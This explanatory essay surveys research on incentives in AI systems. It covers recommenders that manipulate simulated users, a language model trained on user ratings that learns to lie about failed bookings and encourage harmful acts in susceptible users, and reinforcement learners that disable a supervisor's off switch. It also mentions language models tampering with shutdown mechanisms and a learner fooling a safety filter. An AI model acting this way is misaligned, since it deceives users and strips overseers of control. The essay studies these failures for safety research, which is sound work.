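A control incentive shows that a variable matters to the agent's score, but not that the agent acts as it does because of that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises the formal definitions of intention that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good once that outcome was guaranteed. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intended to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. When an agent has several reasons, the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would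 make the alternative as good.

The click-maximiser in the two-round example intends to polarise its user, because if the user were going to become polarised anyway, a neutral first post would earn more clicks in total (1.3 against 1.2). In the version where a polarised user gives the second post only 0.55 clicks, the recommender shows neutral posts. It would still do so if the user's moderate opinions were guaranteed, because neutral posts would earn more clicks (1.0 against 0.9). So it doesn't intend to keep the user moderate, although it has a control incentive on the user's opinion. Intention therefore depends on the numbers in a way that this incentive does not. The graphical test is the same for intention and the control incentive. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility, and that every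 such path allows intention under some choice of numbers.

Their revision also corrects a fault in the earlier definition. Suppose a recommender earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether this happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends this outcome, because the outcome is the best one possible under its policy. It also implies that the recommender doesn't intend the viewing it does cause. Under the new definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

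Nobody can read that model directly from a neural network, so Ward and colleagues proposed guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. They proved that this test agrees with their definition if the agent finds the best policy after every change to its environment and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. They applied it to programs trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally lies at the far right of each level. One program kept running to the right when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been running right to get the coin. Another program, which had trained with coins in varied places, changed course.

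Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the added sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the instructions were for, or it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helping against avoiding harm. In a conversation, the only way to guarantee an outcome is to tell the model about it, which can also change the model's beliefs and goals. The conversations were few and hand-picked,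 so they illustrate the test but don't show how reliable it is.

### Recommenders in simulation

Whether a trained system acts on a control incentive depends partly on how its developers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present when some behaviour would improve performance, revealed when the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training, and pursued when it does. A recommender that learns only from the immediate result of each post may never learn that changing its users would improve its performance, in which case the incentive is present but hidden.

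In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from the reward in the next. The program counts only the current reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward rule had not changed. Copies that had cooperated earlier tended to be doing better when the copies were compared, so selection favoured long-term effects that each copy's own learning ignored. Similarly, a recommender that learned from each click separately would show the neutral post first, but developers who kept the copies with the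 most clicks at the end would be selecting for polarisation.

The failure also occurred without selection, in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. When set to count only the current reward, the algorithm still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A program that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, and the algorithm credits the current move with what the previous one earned.

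Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users, by design, grew more interested in any topic it showed them and came back more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. Better predictions explain some of this change, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. But among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those with population-based training caused more change at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

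Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, treating users' interests as delicate but allowing the recommender to influence their loyalty to the service. Across 100 runs, the objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy, and left the drift in loyalty about the same. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift in interests. In this simulation, showing users a topic is enough to change their interests, so the stability condition fails.

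In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could predict shifts in users' preferences before releasing a recommender. They simulated users whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected to see, and trained a neural network on 7,500 histories of what users saw and chose. The network could estimate how preferences would develop under a recommender it had no data on. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. They also trained a third, which was rewarded for recommending items that would have engaged two hypothetical users, one who had kept their initial preferences and one whose preferences had developed under random recommendations.

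| Recommender | Engagement, by users' actual preferences | By their initial preferences | By their preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender earned the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. With their original preferences, the users would have got nothing from what it showed them. The added terms prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The pattern was similar when they trained on the neural network's imitation of those users, which is closer to what a company could do. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation increased engagement, so the experiment shows that reinforcement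 learning can learn to manipulate users, but not how often manipulation would increase engagement on real platforms.

Companies train recommenders for long-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses signals from a user's next few interactions as a stand-in for retention, and reports gains in engagement and retention from long-running tests on live platforms. Both a better service and successful manipulation would raise retention, so we can't tell from these gains which one caused them.

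Real users may also resist the recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences. In the long run, the recommendations no longer directly affect these users' opinions. A diagram that treats opinion as a fixed function of the posts leaves out this resistance, so it overstates how much control the recommender will have once people notice what it is doing.

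### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is like the recommender, except that it is rewarded for approval instead of clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model for its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the settings. Within a few rounds of training, it began encouraging users who wanted support for drug use or violence, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

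In one of the four settings, the model could earn the rating only by changing what a user did. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The path from the message through the user's action to the rating matches the one in the control-incentive criterion, although Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In the other settings, the model could earn approval directly, by agreeing with users or lying to them. An objective that removed the path through users' opinions would leave those incentives in place.

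The experiment also shows how a model can use an extra observation. Williams and colleagues gave the model background information about each user, and made only some users willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users would do so, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. In the terms of the previous section, a user's susceptibility had value of information, and training produced a policy that responded to it. Paid raters are harder to exploit like this because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A company removes that protection if it gives a chatbot a memory of each user and then trains it on those users' ratings.

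Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

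All of these experiments used simulated users and conversations in which the model spoke once or twice. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm. Later evidence from real use is mostly about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for their users' well-being, cites updates that OpenAI withdrew because they made its models too flattering. It also cites reports of conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming a user's beliefs as they grew more detached from reality. A model trained for approval can behave like this without any incentive to change opinions, because agreeing with users earns approval and can harden their beliefs as a side effect.

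*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, when a model is trained on human preferences with a fixed reward, stronger optimisation increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring answers. Developers could check for this before training by sampling answers from the original model and scoring them.

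## Four learning algorithms whose actions can be overridden

The simulated recommenders showed that learners with the same reward can behave differently because of how their developers trained them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out one such difference exactly by determining which learners would learn to avoid having a supervisor override their actions. For three common algorithms, this depends on a single term in the learning rule.

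### A decision problem with an override rule

Reinforcement learning usually treats the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, and the learner takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on s and a. The learner tries to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

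A modified-action Markov decision process adds an override rule, written P_A(a | π, s). This is the probability that the world receives action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, it is the probability that the policy gives to a. A safety constraint is an override rule that gives forbidden actions probability zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The same formalism covers a damaged robot arm, errors from compressing a policy to fit a small chip, and a person who takes the wheel of a self-driving car.

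The rule can depend on the whole policy, not only on the action chosen in the current state, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activations before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a learner found inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

### What each algorithm learns from an override

Suppose a warehouse robot starts at a crossroads. It can enter a corridor immediately, or first take a detour, for a reward of −15, to press a button that disables the supervisor's override. In the corridor, it can run to the goal for a reward of 60, walk there for 50, or stop for 0, and the episode then ends. While the override works, the supervisor stops the robot nine times out of ten when it chooses to run, but never when it chooses to walk. Later rewards are not discounted.

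Three of the four algorithms keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total reward to come. After each step they revise one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the executed action, r the reward, s′ the next state, and α a learning rate. V(s′) is an estimate of what the next state is worth, and the algorithms differ only in how they compute it:

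- Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the entry for an action drawn from the learner's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the entry for the action that the world receives next, after any override.

Without overrides, the two versions of Sarsa are the same algorithm. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

All three algorithms learn the same entries for the corridor. The entry for running settles at 60, because it changes only when the robot actually runs. When the supervisor stops the robot, the reward of 0 updates the entry for stopping. So all three choose to run in the corridor, even with the override.

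At the crossroads, Q-learning values the corridor at 60, the highest action value there, and the detour at 60 − 15 = 45, so the robot enters the corridor. Virtual Sarsa gets the same values because it draws the next action from a policy that has learned to run. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, which is a stop nine times out of ten. It values the corridor at 0.1 × 60 = 6, so the robot takes the detour and presses the button.

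The fourth algorithm is an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy instead of keeping a table of values. It adds up the reward each variant earns and shifts towards those that earned the most. These totals include every effect of the override, so the best policy it can find is to enter the corridor and walk.

| Algorithm | Value of entering at once | Value of the detour | Learned policy | Average reward |
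|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 60 | 45 | Enter and run | 6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 60 | 45 | Enter and run | 6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6 | 45 | Press the button, then run | 45 |
| Evolution strategy | 50 | 45 | Enter and walk | 50 |

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can escape an override. An agent with an adversarial state incentive seeks states where overrides matter less, for example by pressing the button. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive changes its own policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by walking, or by making its network look harmless to an inspector. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive. The evolution strategy has both, and would also press the button if the penalty for the detour were 5 instead of 15. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither.

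### What the proofs guarantee

When Q-learning settles, its table satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The override rule doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. The solution is therefore the best table for the ordinary decision process, the one without overrides, and the policy that follows it is optimal for a world that the learner is not in. The proof takes two lines, but Langlois and Everitt count it among their more significant results.

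Virtual Sarsa replaces the maximum with an average over the learner's own policy, which comes to pick the highest entry in each state. Its equation also omits the override rule, and its solution is the same. Empirical Sarsa averages over executed actions, so its equation includes the override rule at every later step. The rule still doesn't affect the current choice, because the algorithm picks the action with the highest entry as if it were sure to be executed. The evolution strategy directly maximises expected reward, including the effect of the override rule.

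Langlois and Everitt also proved that the three table-based algorithms reach these solutions with probability 1 under certain conditions. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and both versions of Sarsa must gradually stop exploring at random. Every action must also be carried out infinitely often in every state, which an override can prevent. If the supervisor stopped the robot every time it chose to run, the table would never record the value of running, however often the robot tried.

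Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution to converge to. In the paper's counterexample, the first of three actions gives a reward of 2, the second gives −2, and the third gives 1 and lets the learner choose again. The override replaces the third action with the second, but only if the policy picks the third every time. As long as the policy sometimes picks something else, the third action has the highest value, so the policy shifts towards it. Once the policy always picks it, the override takes effect and the first action has the highest value. No policy is therefore a best response to the action values it produces. The evolution strategy has no convergence theorem and can get stuck on a policy that is better only than similar policies.

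### The world's diagram and the learner's

In the causal diagram of this problem, the decision node is the policy, because the learner controls its policy but not the actions the world receives. Arrows run to each action from both the policy and the override rule. An information link also runs from the rule to the policy, since training gives the learner experience of being overridden. This diagram admits a response incentive on the override rule, so a modeller who drew it would expect a learner to adapt to the supervisor.

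That prediction is right for the evolution strategy and, in part, for Empirical Sarsa. To predict what Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do, the modeller has to delete the arrows from the override rule to the actions. For Empirical Sarsa, the modeller deletes only the arrow to the current action. Each algorithm optimises for the diagram implied by its learning rule, which can differ from the diagram of the world that supplies its data.

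A wrong belief about the world would have much the same effect, but more experience usually corrects a wrong belief. Q-learning's assumption that its later choices will take effect is part of its learning rule, so no number of overrides will correct it. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could use this to build a learner that doesn't take its off switch into account.

A common objection to incentive analysis is that a trained system contains no causal diagram to analyse. An Alignment Forum summary of the paper, also titled *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cites this case in reply, because the training algorithm is enough to predict the behaviour here. The reply works for algorithms whose assumptions someone has written as an equation.

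### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions in two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the first, an agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must cross a cell where, half the time, a supervisor interrupts it and holds it until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption, but the designers want the agent not to press it.

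In the second world, the goal is gold worth 50, and a flask of whisky worth 5 stands on the direct route. An agent that drinks the whisky makes most of its later moves at random. This time the designers want the agent to take the modification into account and walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to four cells by two, and because random moves do less harm on a small grid, they biased those moves away from the gold.

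| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both environments. Q-learning drinks the whisky for the same reason it ignores the off switch. Its table values the cells beyond the flask as if a drunk agent could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking appears to gain 5 points with no downside. In a third environment, the four algorithms learned three different policies.

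The paper is inconsistent about how much training this took. Its main text reports 15 runs per algorithm and 100 million steps, while an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps each. The commands that Langlois published in *MAMDP Experiments*, the accompanying code, also specify 10 runs. According to the appendix, every run of an algorithm ended in the same behaviour. However, the plotted curves for the off switch show Virtual Sarsa becoming more likely to press the button near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that world, which made individual runs switch back and forth between strategies. The convergence proof assumes a shrinking rate, but learning with one was far too slow there.

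The split between algorithms depends on whether executed actions enter the estimate of the next state's value. Leike and colleagues had instead attributed it to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the policy it follows. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it behaves like Q-learning.

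### Which action goes into the record

So far we have assumed that the learner updates the entry for the action the world received. If it instead updates the entry for the action it chose, the override becomes part of how the world responds to its choices. In the warehouse example, the entry for running in the watched corridor falls to 6, while the entry for walking stays at 50. Q-learning now enters the corridor and walks, as the evolution strategy does.

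A designer could therefore get the desired behavior in both grid worlds by recording executed actions for the off switch and chosen actions for the whisky. This works only if the override in each state depends only on what the policy does in that state, which rules out a supervisor who examines the policy as a whole. The designer also has to make this choice during training, because, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out, it makes no difference to a finished policy.

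Ignoring overrides has a drawback even when it works as intended. The robot trained by Q-learning leaves the button alone, but it keeps trying to run, and it will run freely if the supervisor goes home. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports the same problem in control engineering, where a policy trained without regard to a safety filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions.

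### Neural networks

The proofs cover learners with a separate table entry for every state and action. A deep learner replaces the table with a neural network. Leike and colleagues had already trained two deep learners in the original grid worlds, for a million steps each. One was Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning. It ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after a small code change made it learn from the executed action instead of the one it had proposed. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but stopped when Leike and colleagues gave it Sarsa's update rule.

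One technical setting could reverse the whisky result. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps, then adds its own estimate of the rewards that follow. Leike and colleagues switched this off because with three-step sums the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The sums include rewards received during the random moves, so the modification affects the values the agent learns. Developers choose such settings to speed up learning, and may not notice that they also change how the agent responds to an override.

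In a neural network, unlike in a table, an update for one state also changes behaviour in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) studies learners that sometimes try actions the rules of their environment forbid. Learning not to take an action where it is forbidden can make the action exponentially less likely in states the learner has never visited, even where it is allowed.

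### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Many deep reinforcement learning agents use these methods, and developers also train language models with them. Leike and colleagues' second agent, A2C, used one and learned to press the button.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in one further experiment. The agent had three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favoured actions that the policy was unlikely to choose. The three table-based algorithms always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly chose the worst action, which led the override to favour the best, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, which was worse than ignoring the override.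 Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour to future work.

Research on safety filters, which replace a robot's unsafe actions with safe ones, has since provided some of the theory. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training with a filter that substitutes the nearest safe action. One treats the filter as part of the environment and the other as part of the policy. They proved that both have the same optimal values and that, for methods like A2C, both produce identical updates at every step. Either way, the learner's estimates include the filter's effects. This fits with A2C pressing the button, although the filters in these proofs can't be switched off.

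An agent can learn to take a filter into account without learning to behave well on its own. Suppose the supervisor made the robot walk whenever it chose to run. Running and walking would then both earn 50, and the robot would have no reason to prefer walking. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In one of their illustrations, a policy got stuck on an unsafe action because the filter made nearby unsafe actions equally good. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that such an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly once the filter is removed.

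Recording the executed action makes a Q-learner ignore overrides, but the same method can lower a policy-gradient learner's performance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested it on a simulated drone, with five versions of deep learning algorithms and ten runs of each. When a filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, learning from the executed actions lowered performance. The harm was especially clear for PPO, a popular policy-gradient method that assumes its data come from its current policy. Actions the filter picks at random break this assumption.

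Researchers have made a similar comparison in video games. Programs that play strategy games often use a mask, an override that removes illegal moves and shares their probability among the legal ones. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, gave a theoretical justification for including the mask when computing learning updates. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports that applying the mask only when choosing moves, and ignoring it in the updates, can do just as well in simple tasks but does clearly worse in a full strategy game. These studies measured performance and gave the learner no way to disable the override, so they don't show whether a program that ignores the mask in its updates would leave an off switch alone.

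In the drone experiments, subtracting a penalty each time the filter intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. But a learner penalized for every intervention would also gain by disabling the filter, if it could. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) avoids the penalty by training the policy to imitate the safe actions that the filter let through or substituted, with more weight on those that turned out well.

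Indifference to an off switch can also come from the reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep learners in grid worlds where pressing a button makes the episode longer. Their reward encourages an agent to vary the length of its episodes at random while still doing well within each one. They score its neutrality by the entropy

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

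summed over the possible lengths l. With two possible lengths, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when each occurs half the time. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. Nobody has to know which diagram the learning rule assumes in order to use this method, but the evidence for it still comes from grid worlds, whereas *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites tests in which language models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

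## A mouse on ice, and how to test whether a system is an agent

Langlois and Everitt predicted how the four learning algorithms would treat an override by working out from the equations which arrows each learning rule leaves out. For most systems nobody has such an equation, so the modeller draws the diagram from judgement. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues propose replacing that judgement with experiments. The experimenter changes how the world works, checks whether the system's behaviour changes too, and infers from the responses which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

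### The mouse and the rock

The method rests on a definition. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are

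going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the cheese moves to the left nine times in ten, the two numbers swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the ice changes so that the mouse ends up where it chose only a quarter of the time. If both changes happen together, right is best again. A mouse that learns of these changes and adapts is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't adapt in this way, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

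The rock is a problem for definitions based only on what a system actually does. In 2018 Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if its behaviour has a much shorter description when we assume it pursues an objective. The rock behaves exactly as something trying to stop the water would, so this definition may count it as an agent. The mouse is also hard to classify as an agent under this definition, because assuming an objective can hardly shorten the description "always go right".

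### Turning experiments into a diagram

Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in the diagram with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines it. The mouse's choice is paired with its policy, its position with the slip probability, and getting the cheese with the probability that the cheese is on the right. A graph with both kinds of variable is called a mechanised causal graph. It can have arrows between mechanism variables, and an arrow from the slip probability to the policy means that the mouse adapts to how slippery the ice is.

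Changing a mechanism is a pre-policy change, so an experimenter with a real mouse would move the cheese in every round, wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and then count how often it goes each way. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down on the left changes its position in that round but does not change any mechanism.

To find the arrows between variables, the first algorithm holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of the two, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are thirty ordered pairs to test. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, and Kenton and colleagues estimated in a forum discussion of the paper that the work grows at the same rate. But for each pair, the algorithm as written may have to try every setting of all the other variables, and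 the number of settings grows exponentially.

The algorithm then separates what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. It labels an arrow between the mechanisms of W and V "terminal" if two conditions hold:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's when nothing else depends on W.
- V's mechanism stops responding when nothing depends on V.

The arrow from the cheese probability to the mouse's policy is terminal because it meets both conditions. The first holds because nothing in the diagram depends on getting the cheese. The second holds because, if the floor threw the mouse left or right whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to react to where the cheese is. The arrow from the slip probability fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if it got the cheese regardless of its position.

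The second algorithm turns this graph into an ordinary influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance node. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, so a modeller can use it to check an existing diagram. It determines whether a policy should respond to a variable's mechanism by giving that variable an extra parent and applying d-separation. The policy should respond if an open path leads from the extra parent to the agent's utility when the decision and its observations are known. If an experiment finds no response where the algorithm predicts one, that is evidence against the diagram.

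Whether a variable is labelled a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the reading is either correct or not. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility, as though the designer wanted that kind of thermometer for its own sake. A modeller who leaves out a system's actual goal will label a proxy as the utility, and may predict badly when a new option lets the system achieve one without the other.

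### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the true diagram under five assumptions.

- **Each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group.** Suppose a household robot shares its owner's utility but has to learn the owner's preferences by watching. The algorithms assign the decisions of both to a single agent. The algorithms can also miss an agent completely if its choice has no effect on its own utility, and it can gain only because another agent adapts to its policy.
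- **Every agent responds optimally to every change.** A mouse that goes right out of habit, or has not noticed that the cheese moved, looks like part of the scenery.
- **Agents break ties in a fixed way.** Suppose the floor throws the mouse about at random, so that its choice makes no difference, but it still switches sides whenever the cheese moves. The second condition for a terminal arrow then fails, and the algorithm doesn't recognise the mouse's choice as a decision.
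- **Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows coming in.** Suppose a keeper who is not in the model salts the ice to help the mouse whenever the cheese is moved. The algorithms then label the mouse's position a decision, because its mechanism adapts for a purpose.
- **The experimenter can set each variable to any function of its parents.** If the experimenter can only vary the chance of cheese on the right between 0.6 and 0.9, going right is always best. The mouse never changes its policy, and the experiment can't distinguish it from a rock.

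Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. The second looks at least as demanding for trained systems, since few respond optimally to every change. When the assumptions fail, finding that a system adapts is usually more informative than finding that it doesn't. A system may fail to adapt because it has no goal, because it didn't learn of the change, or because the change was too small to matter.

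### Incentives that an ordinary diagram leaves out

Many reinforcement learning systems have two trained parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a system controlled the mouse, the critic would settle on 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, and the actor would go right. The critic's utility is

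−(R − Q(A))²

where A is the action, R the reward and Q(A) the critic's estimate for that action. The actor's utility is Q(A).

Suppose a modeller treats the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance node. The critic's estimates affect its utility, but not through the mouse's position or the cheese. A control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility, so the critic has no control incentive on either. Yet the system as a whole steers the mouse towards the cheese, and would steer it left if the cheese moved there. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

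If the slip reverses while the actor's policy is held fixed, the critic's estimates change. If the estimates are held fixed instead, the actor doesn't change its policy, because it responds only to changes in those estimates. Both parts are therefore agents. The critic influences the action by shaping the actor's policy during training, and the single-agent diagram of one round is mistaken because it has no arrow for this influence.

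The control-incentive criterion covers only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues leave a version for several agents to future work. Until then, a modeller can leave out the critic and keep the action, the state and the reward. The resulting diagram has one agent and, as one would expect, a control incentive on both the state and the reward, so in this case it gives a better prediction than the more detailed diagram.

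Similar reasoning casts doubt on the redesigned recommender that Everitt and colleagues scored on predicted clicks. Suppose the company trained its model of the user on past clicks. If users began to react differently to polarising posts, the click data would change, which would change the predictions and the scores, and the recommender would learn to choose different posts. In the mechanised graph, a path runs from the rule for users' influenced opinions, through the scoring rule, to the policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although the ordinary diagram shows no control incentive on them. If the company obtained the user model by a method that did not depend on how posts change people, the path would disappear, but the ordinary diagram would look the same.

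Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows. This condition applies to all the graphical criteria in the earlier cases. To check it, designers have to ask which variables a scoring rule uses and where the rule came from.

### A frozen policy and the process that trained it

Suppose a program controls a toy mouse and learns by trial and error until it always goes to the right. Its developers then stop the training and change something. The table compares the old policy with the best policy that retraining could find.

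| Change | Chance of cheese, old policy | Chance of cheese, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cheese is on the left nine times in ten | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Slip is reversed | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The program can see where the cheese is | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A rope leads to the right without slipping | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The old policy goes right in every row. By the adaptation test, neither the trained program alone nor the rock is an agent, but the program together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process adapts.

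The last two rows are expanded option sets. A developer who adds the rope after training will see the program ignore it, and may wrongly conclude that the rope is harmless. If the rope is still there during the next training run, the new version will probably use it. A recommender that keeps learning from each day's clicks doesn't wait for a separate training run, so a new option can change its behaviour without anyone deciding to retrain it.

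Including the creation process makes the definition very broad. A forum commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Kenton and colleagues replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. They contrasted these systems with "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves, as a human can without evolving again. They hadn't worked this idea out, but forecasters need the distinction because a proper agent may exploit a new option as soon as it appears.

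It also helps to ask how quickly a system adapts. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species may take thousands of generations to evolve thicker fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts by making changes that last different lengths of time, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without the change.

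### Telling a language model about the change

A language model's weights, like the toy mouse's policy, are usually frozen once the model is in use, but the model can read in its prompt that something has changed. MacDermott and colleagues put language models in Dennett's highest class for this reason, and because they learn so much from human writing during training.

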